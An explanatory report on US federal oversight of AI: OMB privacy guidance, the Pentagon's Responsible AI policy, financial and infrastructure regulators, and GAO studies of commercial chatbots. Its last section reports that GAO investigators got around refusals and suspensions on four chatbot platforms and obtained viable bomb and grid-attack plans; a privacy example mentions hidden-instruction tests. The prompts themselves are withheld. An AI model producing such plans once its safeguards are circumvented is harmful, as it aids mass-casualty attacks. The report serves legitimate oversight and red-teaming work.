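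The panel also named 13 obstacles to managing the risks. GAO set aside three that it couldn't reasonably expect OMB guidance to fix: gaps in the law, the slow pace of legislation and a widespread belief that privacy is unattainable. It compared the other ten with five OMB documents, including both April 2025 memoranda.

| Challenge | Coverage in OMB guidance | What GAO found missing |
|---|---|---|
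| Workforce skills | Full | Nothing |
| Expanding AI use while protecting privacy | Full | Nothing |
| Auditing models that involve sensitive data | Partial | How to avoid exposing the data during an audit |
| Separating sensitive data from a product | Partial | How to store data so that sensitive parts stay apart |
| Best practices for reducing privacy risks | Partial | Clear rules for AI that agencies build themselves |
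| Metrics and incentives | Partial | Measures of AI's effect on privacy |
| Public understanding of AI | Partial | How to ensure people know what they are consenting to |
| Privacy-protecting technology | Partial | Which tools agencies could use |
| Openness about how AI uses sensitive data | Partial | How privacy impact assessments should deal with AI |
| Trade-offs between performance and privacy | Partial | What to consider when privacy protection affects performance |

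GAO rated none of the ten challenges as wholly unaddressed, but guidance that covered any aspect of a challenge received at least a partial rating. The ratings also cover only OMB's written guidance, not what agencies have achieved. Workforce skills received the top rating largely because OMB tells agencies to train staff and urges them to recruit technical talent. Less than three weeks later, GAO reported in its purchasing audit that all five agencies considered their limited access to experts a problem.

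GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks, and that it issue guidance or help agencies share information on the eight partly covered challenges. GAO had shown OMB its preliminary ratings and asked why the gaps existed. OMB gave no comments then or on the draft report, so it has not accepted or disputed the recommendations on the record.

### Example: a chatbot that "does not leak personal data"

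A benefits agency might want a chatbot that can look up a claimant's file and answer questions about it. If the vendor says the product does not leak personal data, that could mean at least three things: the chatbot never shows one claimant's file to another, the underlying model never repeats personal details from its training data, or the vendor never reuses the conversations. Each claim needs different evidence, so the agency should write all three into the contract.

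A federal agency buying an AI system can ask for the vendor's test methods and results, a description of the training data, and terms on who may keep or read users' conversations. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, the agency must also complete a privacy impact assessment before buying a system that collects identifiable information. However, GAO found that OMB doesn't explain how these assessments should deal with AI.

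The first claim is the easiest to test. The agency can fill a test copy with invented claimants, each with a unique fake bank account number, and withhold the list from the vendor. Testers then log in as one claimant and try to get another's details by asking directly, pretending to be a relative, or hiding instructions in an uploaded letter. If another claimant's number appears, the claim is false. Using invented records also avoids exposing real people's data during the test, a risk that GAO found OMB's guidance did not fully address, among other problems.

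A test that finds no leaks proves less than one that finds a leak. As with refusals, even if 1,000 test conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent, which would mean about 300 leaks a month in a system that handles 100,000 conversations a month.

The agency can only partly test whether the model repeats training data. It can try prompting the model for personal details, but without access to the training data it may be unable to tell a memorized fact from a lucky guess. It can hardly test whether the vendor reuses conversations, because the evidence is in the vendor's systems. The contract can forbid reuse, but the agency would need access to the vendor's records, or an auditor with such access, to confirm compliance.

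If the contract includes GSA's clause, the agency can keep testing the chatbot after launch, and the vendor must report any material weakening of the safeguards within seven days. If the chatbot leaks data, the agency can suspend it immediately. The agency can also end the contract for cause, but the clause caps the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25 percent of the order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

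The public will see much less. The inventory entry should normally name the vendor and state whether the chatbot involves personal information. If the chatbot only answers questions, the agency may decide it isn't high-impact and skip the risk questions. Neither OMB memo requires the agency to publish the results of the fake-records test or announce that the vendor's claim was false. GAO could ask for the results. Another agency considering the same chatbot would depend on the first one to share them. M-25-22 protects only the right to disclose results "internally" and doesn't specify whether that includes other agencies.

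## The Pentagon's Responsible AI office

The Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, uses AI to look for military targets, among many other things. It files no AI inventory, and OMB's purchasing rules exempt national security systems. Instead, the department has its own policy, called Responsible AI. In an October 2026 review, GAO described the policy as the department's way of designing, building and using AI so that people can trust it. In its 2022 plan for the policy, the department argued that trust also speeds adoption, because people hesitate to use a system they are unsure about.

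### The principles and tenets

The policy starts from five ethical principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how the department builds and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and auditors can examine its methods, data sources and documentation.
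- Reliable: each system has a well-defined use, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for that use throughout its life.
- Governable: people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

These principles describe a good system without assigning anyone the work of producing one. In May 2021 the deputy secretary added six "tenets" about how the department should organize that work:

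| Tenet | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Governance | Oversight structures in each part of the department and across it |
| Warfighter trust | Training, and testing that includes real-time monitoring and user feedback |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools and guidance for managing risk from design through purchase and use |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI in the formal requirements for new systems |
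| Ecosystem | Cooperation with industry, universities and allies |
| Workforce | Recruiting and training people who can apply the policy |

The tenet on requirements affects a program most directly, because engineers build to the requirements and testers test against them. If the requirements for a target-recognition tool cover only its speed and range, nobody has to measure how often it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher.

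The tenets have little legal force. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, described them as "a memo, right, at the end of the day" in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Czyz contrasted the memo with a department instruction, a formal internal rule, but said the department has signaled that its staff should implement the tenets.

### Who is in charge

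The 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 tasks, called "lines of effort," and assigned them to offices around the department, with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) in the lead. The officer's organization, also called the CDAO, replaced an earlier AI center in 2022. It provides policy, guidance and services such as training. The military services and defense agencies, known as the department's components, have to apply the guidance and find the people and money to do so.

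Within the CDAO, the Responsible AI Division has the most direct role. Officials told GAO that its task was to build trust through rigorous testing and monitoring while easing policy and regulatory barriers. A second unit, the Policy Branch, checks AI uses against existing policy to find gaps and safety problems. A third unit plans to collect lessons from across the department.

The CDAO has lost some of its standing. A 2021 memo quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025) made it the department's "senior official" for strengthening and integrating data and AI. It reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Some analysts warned that the move could sideline AI work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told the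 outlet that the office can now move much faster. Both could be right, since an office may deliver technology faster and still have less influence when it objects to something.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) strategy memorandum, which Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, directs the military to become an "AI-first" force. Under the heading "Speed Wins," Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it.

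Several of Hegseth's orders affect safety checks. The CDAO must get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers." A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The tenets come from a memo, so the board could presumably waive requirements based only on them.

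The strategy also defines Responsible AI. It forbids models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Contracts for AI services were to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. This language removes one outside limit on the military's use of a model, because developers' usage policies can prohibit legal uses that the developer considers dangerous.

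The section does not mention testing, monitoring or human judgment. It also does not repeal the 2020 principles or the tenets, which GAO still describes as part of the department's approach. But Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, so it is hard to know how much weight a program manager should give the older documents when they slow a project down.

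Hegseth's approach could expose some faults sooner than a long review would. He wants small teams to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback within days and improve it quickly. This feedback works best for faults that operators notice. They will report a planning tool that crashes, but they may never learn that an image-analysis tool misses one vehicle in fifty unless someone checks its output against what was actually there. Frequent model updates make these checks more important, because tests of one version may not apply to the next.

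### GAO's survey of ten AI uses

A Senate committee report on the fiscal year 2025 defense authorization bill called for GAO to examine how the department was implementing and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance. GAO began the audit in September 2024, before the strategy existed, and finished it in October 2026.

The CDAO told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), that figure is probably too low because officials were still seeking information. GAO had found in March 2022 that the department's AI inventory was incomplete, partly because it excluded classified work. GAO recommended a roadmap for completing the inventory and closed the recommendation after the department supplied one, but the department still had no full count four years after the 2022 report.

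For a closer look, GAO surveyed ten components about one AI use each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The selected uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes gives the fullest account of the answers:

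| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
| Requirements for the selected use | Four said none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks in operation | Six had identified some; four had not |

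The four answers about requirements are the most worrying, because the 2021 memo calls for Responsible AI in all applicable AI requirements. However, Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. A team that has barely written any requirements could truthfully answer that none match the tenets, and still add some that do later.

"Don't know" is also ambiguous, since someone else may have planned the monitoring without telling the respondent. But monitoring needs staff, data and a person who acts on the results, so it is a bad sign when an official answering for the project can't say whether any is planned.

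The six components that reported finding risks may have been more careful than the four that reported none, because finding risks is part of managing a project responsibly.

Some respondents described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems. According to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force reported that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This lack of transparency conflicts with the traceability principle, and the military can't fix it alone.

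### What ten cases can show

GAO cautions that its results don't generalize to the department, so they don't show that 40 percent of the Pentagon's AI lacks suitable requirements. The ten uses are fewer than 3 percent of the 378 reported, and the survey gives the Defense Threat Reduction Agency the same weight as the entire Army. Even if the ten uses had been chosen at random and four had the problem, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would be wide, from about 12 to 74 percent.

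But four cases out of ten are hard to dismiss as chance. If only 5 percent of the department's AI uses had this problem, a random draw of ten would include four or more about once in a thousand times. The ten were not a random draw, so this doesn't prove that the problem is common, but if it is rare, the selection must have leaned heavily toward weak or very new projects.

The survey also shows that the tenets don't reliably reach programs even after the department's leaders endorse them. GAO found four cases in which they hadn't, in four different components, more than four years after the 2021 memo. Hegseth's strategy can't be the cause, because the survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, before the strategy was issued.

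The favorable answers deserve less trust than the unfavorable ones because officials were describing their own projects and had little reason to invent a shortcoming. The seven who expected continuous monitoring were also making a prediction, and an auditor would need the monitoring plan and, once the system was in use, the logs to check it. An oversight body set up "in guidance" formally exists, but GAO would have to review its meetings and decisions to learn whether it does anything.

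### The council that stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Working Council has been the department's permanent forum for staff working on the policy since May 2021, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on AI risk management. According to Bot Mutiny, officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration." The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting information about other components' practices while building its own governance structure.

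The council is meeting again, but it has no charter that sets out members' responsibilities or how often they should meet. GAO concluded that it could lapse again.

Staffing is a more basic problem. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled as of February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the others or grow while the office was restructuring. Three people can't closely review 378 AI uses, though the department's approach leaves most of the detailed work to the components. Survey respondents told GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them apply the policy.

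The implementation plan is also unfinished. CDAO records from April 2026 show 29 of its 64 lines of effort as incomplete, almost four years after the department issued the plan. In a November 2024 evaluation of how the CDAO provides and governs AI, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) had already found that the CDAO was overdue on some of its work.

These findings are stronger evidence about the department as a whole than the survey is, because they concern the central office and don't depend on which ten AI uses GAO selected. There is also a reason to believe the figures, since they come from the CDAO's own officials and records and make the office look bad.

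### The recommendations and the request to Congress

GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the council defining roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and that it address the Responsible AI Division's workforce needs. The department agreed with both recommendations in an email.

A GAO representative told NPR that the department had not made the changes as of October 22. That was only eight days after publication, and the department's written response isn't due until about April 12, 2027, so the lack of changes means little. A charter should be easy to write, so the staffing recommendation will be a better test of the department's follow-through, because the department has agreed to address a shortage that its own officials did not expect to fix soon.

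GAO also suggested, in a matter for congressional consideration, that Congress direct the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open as of May 2026. GAO didn't simply repeat the recommendations because of their history.

GAO made seven recommendations in its March 2022 report. The department agreed with all of them and has carried out every one except the collaboration recommendation, which is to issue guidance defining who does what when components work together on AI. Officials planned to define those roles in a directive that would follow the CDAO's charter. The charter came out in November 2024, but the directive had not appeared by August 2025. That month the department reorganized the CDAO and ordered an update of the charter.

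The workforce recommendations come from a December 2023 report, in which GAO found that the department couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility for working this out, set a timeline, and make its personnel plans consistent. The department partially agreed. In August 2024 it promised to label AI jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and finish the wider work by March 2027, but said it needed more money. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further information. GAO considers the recommendation on personnel plans partly addressed and the other two open.

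The new recommendations address unclear roles and a shortage of people with the right skills, the same two weaknesses as before but on a smaller scale. The department agreed to recommendations in 2022 but did not produce the guidance on roles, so its agreement in 2026 is weak evidence that a fix is coming. Congress could set a legal deadline or attach conditions to the department's budget.

Congress took one step in that direction with Section 1533 of the 2026 defense authorization act. The section sets up a team to write mandatory assessment and oversight requirements for the department's AI models, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by ARI, an advocacy group that supports such rules. The team is to create a standard assessment framework, match the depth of each assessment to the risk, and set up a process for reviewing and approving AI uses. That would go well beyond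 the tenets, which have no approval step of their own. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive the statute, but it may be able to waive the team's requirements if the department treats them as internal policy.

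## Regulators of credit unions and critical infrastructure

Bank examiners can ask a bank how it uses AI whether or not the bank sells anything to the government, and they don't need an AI law to do so. Lending laws apply equally to decisions made by loan officers and by machine-learning models, so an examiner who checks a bank's lending may also check its model. In May 2025, GAO published an audit of how financial regulators oversee AI in this way.

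Four regulators supervise the soundness of banks and credit unions. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) divide the banks among them. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions, which are nonprofit lenders owned by their members. All four told GAO that they typically review AI as part of a broader examination, if they identify it as relevant during planning.

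Between fiscal year 2020 and the audit, these examinations led OCC to formally tell banks 17 times to fix a problem related to AI. NCUA issued one comparable document and also sent a letter to a credit union whose AI-driven program approved loans instantly without steps such as verifying income.

The OCC also reviewed AI at seven large banks from 2019 to 2023. Many had satisfactory controls, but some had rated their AI models as low risk, which can mean fewer checks. Banks classify their own models, much as federal agencies decide whether their own AI is high-impact.

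Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) reported in October, in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, that three US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they use Chinese technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The same month, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

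### Model risk management

Banks used statistical models to score borrowers long before most people called them AI. Regulators expect banks to test these models before relying on them and to keep checking them afterward, a practice known as model risk management. "Model risk" is the potential for loss from decisions based on a model's output, including loss from using a sound model for the wrong purpose.

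The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with OCC and the FDIC on April 17, describes the current approach. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developers state what the model is for and test it on loans they did not use to build it, ideally including loans from a different period.
2. Experts with enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to force changes, examine the model's design, assumptions and data. This is part of validation, which generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need may start earlier, with limits on how it uses the model.
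3. The bank compares the model's predictions with what borrowers actually did.
4. After launch, the bank repeats the comparison, because a model built in good times may fail in a recession.

A bank that buys a model may never receive its code, data or methodology. The regulators still consider validation important, and either the bank's own staff or outsiders can do it.

In its 2025 audit, GAO compared NCUA's guidance with an earlier version of the bank regulators' guidance, from 2011, which covered every type of model. NCUA's guidance, last updated in October 2016, covered only models of interest rate risk, although credit unions also use models to approve loans and detect fraud. GAO recommended that NCUA cover more types of models and add detail. NCUA generally agreed but promised only to review current good practice and provide "information and clarity." GAO replied that NCUA should also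 update the guidance. GAO still lists the recommendation as open and has not confirmed any action.

The 2026 revision makes the bank regulators' guidance a weaker model for NCUA to follow. The revised guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a size only a handful of credit unions reach, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. Under the revision, examiners won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). If NCUA adopted the new text as written, the guidance would exclude most of the institutions GAO was concerned about.

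The OCC partly filled the gap on generative AI in autumn 2026 with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) advises them to judge an AI system by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced it is. A simple agent that can move money may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The framework's 16 components include testing and supplier risk, but it applies to the banks the OCC supervises, not to credit unions.

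### Who can examine a supplier

Federal law lets bank regulators examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank, to the same extent as if the bank did the work on its own premises. Without this power, a bank could keep examiners from reviewing part of its business by outsourcing it.

Congress has not given NCUA the same power. NCUA can examine how a credit union manages its suppliers, but it can't examine the suppliers' work. The gap is serious for AI because credit unions typically can't afford to build their own systems. NCUA officials told GAO that credit unions use outside companies' models for loan decisions, risk management and customer support.

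NCUA did have the power from 1998 to 2001, while financial institutions prepared their computers for the year 2000, according to The League Insider's *Former NCUA Chairs Join Push for Third-Party Vendor Authority*. In 2015 GAO recommended that Congress consider granting it again, and it repeated the recommendation in its 2025 audit. A House committee approved a bill to restore the power by 24 votes to 22 in 2022, but the full House never considered it. The latest attempt, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Strengthening Oversight for the Financial Sector Act of 2026* (2026), has not become law. It would delete the clause that ended NCUA's power.

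Some credit unions oppose the change. The Defense Credit Union Council argued that Congress should first identify the specific gap and consult the credit unions that would bear the costs, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators would get more authority over tech providers under House bill*.

NCUA itself has become less supportive of having the power to examine credit unions' suppliers. In *Third-Party Vendor Authority*, it had argued for the power and planned to prioritize examinations by risk. By 2025, its chairman was warning GAO that suppliers might respond by offering credit unions fewer or worse services. Later that year, NCUA told a federal council that it may no longer need the power, according to *Overheated data center knocked 23 credit unions offline* (Pape, 2026), published after a supplier's outage in September 2026. The outage showed how many credit unions can depend on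 a single company, although it was not an AI failure and an examination might not have prevented it.

A lack of information can also slow the response to an incident. The American Banker opinion piece *NCUA has a regulatory blind spot. Congress must act to eliminate it* describes an earlier case in which suppliers refused for several days to tell NCUA how many credit unions an incident had affected. A third party eventually volunteered a partial list.

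Two proposals from 2026 would change how credit unions deal with suppliers, but neither would let NCUA examine the suppliers. To reduce costs, NCUA proposed removing a provision on service contracts from its regulations. In September, it joined the three bank regulators in proposing new guidance on supplier risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). The agencies have extended the comment period to December 16, Newsroom America reports.

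### Example: a supplier's lending model

Suppose a credit union buys a lending model from a supplier, which claims that only 2 percent of the borrowers the model approves will default. The credit union sends each loan application to the supplier, the model returns a decision, and the credit union makes the loan if the model approves it.

Examiners from the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) can review a credit union's contract with the supplier of a lending model, its reasons for choosing that supplier, any test results the supplier has shared, and the loan records. If the credit union's controls are poor, NCUA can press it to improve them. But examiners can't go to the supplier to inspect the training data, test the model, or find out whether the supplier has changed it recently.

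The loan records are a slow and weak check on the supplier's claim. If the model predicts two defaults among the credit union's 100 loans and three borrowers default, that means very little, because three or more would default about a third of the time even if the model were accurate. If 50 credit unions use the model and each gets the same result, together they have 150 defaults where the model predicted 100. If the model were accurate and borrowers defaulted independently of one another, a result that bad would occur less than once in 100,000 times. Either the model is wrong or something like a recession has hit all the borrowers at once.

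The supplier can see this pattern if its customers report their defaults. NCUA could also collect the figures, but it would first have to find out which credit unions use the model, and it can't require the supplier to provide a list.

Loan records also can't show which rejected applicants would have repaid. To find out whether the model unfairly rejects people from one neighborhood, a tester could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the address. A credit union could negotiate the right to do this, but a small one may have neither the staff nor the bargaining power.

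If a bank bought the same model, its regulator could also examine the supplier's lending service. But if the supplier had built its product on a frontier model rented from a developer, the regulator might not be able to examine the developer. The regulator's power covers services performed for the bank, and it is less clear how far it extends to a company that serves only the supplier. Even with access to the developer, a bank examiner would check whether the loans were sound and lawful, and would have little reason to test whether the frontier model helps people build weapons.

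### AI risks to critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure provides essentials such as water, electricity and food. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 gave nine agencies 90 days to assess how AI could endanger the infrastructure sectors they help protect. The agencies were the Departments of the Treasury, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services, along with the Environmental Protection Agency and the General Services Administration.

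The agencies produced 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector, elections. They sent these to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and were to update them every year. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also takes part in federal testing of AI models, coordinated the work and supplied a template.

GAO checked all 17 in an audit published in December 2024. Unlike its survey of ten Pentagon projects, this audit therefore didn't depend on a sample. GAO drew six steps from federal guidance, and no assessment completed all of them:

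| Step | What the assessment needed | Result for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | Purpose, scope, sources, approach and assumptions | 15 complete, 2 partial |
| Identify uses of AI | Current or possible uses in the sector | 17 complete |
| Identify potential risks | Threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 16 partial, 1 missing |
| Evaluate the level of risk | A measure combining likelihood and size of harm | None complete |
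| Identify mitigation strategies | Ways to reduce the risks | 16 complete, 1 missing |
| Match strategies to risks | Which measure addresses which risk | 7 partial, 10 missing |

Most of the assessments described the harm AI could do, but only one identified how likely it was. None combined the two into a level of risk, so they offered little basis for deciding which problem to fix first. Suppose a water utility has one AI tool with a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing $1 million in damage, and another with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion. The expected yearly losses are $100,000 and $1 million, so the second tool needs attention first, although it is a hundred times less likely to fail. An assessment that lists both tools and recommends backup systems would not show that.

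The agencies had some good excuses. They had only 90 days, and DHS did not ask for likelihood, level of risk or a match between risks and remedies in its template. They also had so little data on AI failures that many of the probabilities would have been guesses, but even rough ranges, with reasons, would have helped DHS compare sectors.

GAO did not name the agencies or sectors in its findings because the assessments may contain sensitive information, so the public can't tell which sector had no mitigation strategies.

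CISA issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood and level of risk. GAO recommended that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps and share the revised template with every agency involved. DHS agreed and expected to finish by March 31, 2025.

DHS missed that date, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open. GAO had wanted the new guidance in time for the second round of assessments, which was due in January 2025, days after President Trump rescinded Order 14110. In March 2025 another order began a review of infrastructure policy, and DHS told GAO that it had paused work under a related 2024 memorandum because of the review. As of February 2026, DHS expected to finish by March 31, 2027, two years later than it first planned.

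### Models that no single industry owns

Industry regulators are well placed to check an AI system used for a specific task. A bank examiner can recognize a bad loan, compare a model's predictions with actual repayments, and hold the bank responsible when they don't match. The examiner can also require the bank to correct a problem without first proving that anyone lied about the model. But examination findings are generally confidential, so customers and other buyers of the model may never learn of them.

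A general-purpose model can be used in many industries. A bank may use it to answer customers, a hospital to summarize records, and a power company to write code. Each industry's regulator might find its industry's use acceptable without any regulator examining the model as a whole. If a model update introduced the same fault everywhere, several regulators could be investigating what looked like separate problems. In its audit of financial services, GAO warned of a version of this risk, in which many institutions depend on a few AI suppliers and one failure affects them all.

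Some dangers to supervised companies come from other people's use of AI. According to Anand and colleagues, the security company CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. If a US bank were attacked in a similar way, its regulator could examine the bank's defenses. But the attacker would be using the model, and the bank might have no contract with the model's developer, so the regulator would have no obvious way to check the developer's claims about safeguards against hacking.

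The infrastructure assessments included attacks that use AI, one of the three risk categories in CISA's guidance. But an assessment of the water sector can lead only to better protection for water systems. It does not give the Environmental Protection Agency the right to test the AI model an attacker uses or to make the model's developer strengthen its safeguards. A regulator with authority across industries, such as the Federal Trade Commission, can act against a developer directly, but mainly over unfair or deceptive business practices.

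## GAO's studies of commercial AI systems

GAO has no right to enter a developer's offices, but it studies commercial AI systems in two ways. For its technology assessments, it interviews companies and reads what they publish. In spring 2026, without telling the companies, its investigators also opened ordinary accounts with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning attacks.

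### How a technology assessment works

A technology assessment explains to Congress what a technology can do, what limits it, and what governments or companies could do about its risks. Unlike a performance audit, it doesn't judge an agency against a standard. GAO usually offers policy options instead of recommendations and describes the opportunities and drawbacks of each.

GAO published *AI and Cybersecurity* on November 20, 2026. For the report, it reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people from agencies, universities and industry, and held a multiday meeting of experts. It then set out 16 policy options under four goals, such as closing research gaps and strengthening the cybersecurity workforce. GAO calls the options "a menu of alternatives" for policymakers, which it says include legislatures, agencies, standards organizations and industry.

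One policy option is to require human authorization before an AI security tool takes a consequential action. No one is required to respond to a policy option. If GAO had made this a recommendation, it would have named an agency to carry it out, and that agency would have had to respond to Congress in writing within 180 days.

Companies are probably more willing to talk to GAO for an assessment because it doesn't end with a finding against any of them. But they can still decline an interview or leave a question unanswered.

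### What developers told GAO

In October 2024, GAO published an assessment that describes how companies test generative AI, which creates text, images and other content. Developers described red teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also said they monitor models after release for uses that break their policies. One developer told GAO that it collects information from users who violate its policies and restricts their access to the model.

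GAO was careful to write that developers "state that they monitor" their models, which reports a safety claim without verifying it. To verify the claim, GAO would have needed to know how many violations the monitoring caught and how many it missed, which is harder to determine.

Outsiders also have trouble checking claims about training data. A developer might say it filtered bomb-making instructions out of the data. If the model refuses to answer questions about bombs, the filtering may have worked, or a safeguard may be blocking an answer the model could otherwise give. Testers could tell the difference more easily with the safeguards removed, as in some tests by the Commerce Department's AI testing center, but they would need the developer's cooperation.

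Access to a developer's records would solve only part of this problem. No record shows how likely a model is to help a criminal, so GAO would still have to choose a test and justify its choice.

### No agreed test for hacking ability

The November 2026 assessment found that choosing a test is also a problem in cybersecurity. Experts GAO consulted said there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating how well generative AI attacks or defends computer systems. Two developers can truthfully announce that their models passed a hacking evaluation even if one evaluation was much easier than the other.

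The evidence of actual attacks also comes largely from companies. GAO gives two examples from 2026, both based on its analysis of industry reporting. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign against poorly secured devices. In June, investigators described a group of AI agents that tested malicious code against different security products. Because companies decide which incidents to publish, these reports can't establish how many other people tried to use AI for attacks and were stopped.

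Most of the 16 policy options are aimed at organizations that use AI to defend themselves. They include checking the output of AI security tools before and during use, and expanding AI testing environments. The most demanding option would restrict autonomous AI in consequential functions until it is certified. Certifiers would need the agreed criteria that GAO found missing, and standards bodies would have to do substantial work to develop them first.

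### The covert tests of spring 2026

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercially available AI to threaten national security and the economy. In response, GAO tested the products itself. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO director Kevin Walsh described the work as something of a departure from the agency's usual reviews of government functions.

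The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, Mascaro (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. GAO dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18.

GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios: building an explosive device to cause mass casualties, and attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. Based on usage statistics, it identified ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the four most-used generative AI platforms as of April 2026. A platform here means the product customers use, including the model and the safeguards around it.

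GAO then randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, which kept the investigators from giving a particular company the harder task. The published results identify the platforms only by letter, from A to D, so readers cannot tell which product produced which plan.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, gives the fullest public account of the procedure outside GAO's own report. The investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began on free accounts and later paid for subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok because they needed higher usage limits. Their first prompts came from published sources, including academic studies, and failed on all four platforms. The investigators then wrote their own prompts as they went.

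According to Brinsa, GAO had decided in advance to end each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. No test reached the 24-hour limit. GAO reports that each platform generated its plan in less than 12 hours, but notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Each of the four platforms at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. GAO got around these safeguards every time, using what it calls common techniques, and all four platforms produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. Each suggested a method and specific targets, and three suggested when to act. GAO withheld the prompts and the most dangerous details from the public version.

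### How GAO checked the plans

A chatbot can produce a plausible plan that would never work, so the investigators had to find out whether these plans were viable. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they consulted a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department. For the grid scenario, they consulted a director at an association of electric companies, Brinsa reports. They also visited suggested locations, found some of the suggested materials on sale, and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities.

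The investigators did not build a device or attack anything, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. Walsh told an interviewer that the experts had confirmed the explosives would detonate and an attack on the grid would have an effect, but they based this on their judgment, not a physical test.

GAO called a plan viable if the information was probably enough for a person to carry it out, according to Brinsa. Police, weather or traffic could still stop the attack. Investigators who compared the plans with the actual sites found that one put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked an obstacle, according to Mascaro.

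The mistakes make the plans less dangerous than a professional's, but the result still holds. An attacker could correct a misplaced road by visiting the site, as GAO's investigators did. An error in the technical instructions would matter much more, but the experts reported none that made the plans unworkable. GAO wrote that if its staff had been malicious and carried out the plans, "we could have caused grave harm." That is probably true, but it goes slightly beyond what GAO checked, because nobody tested whether a person without the investigators' experience could have completed the physical work.

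### What the companies replied

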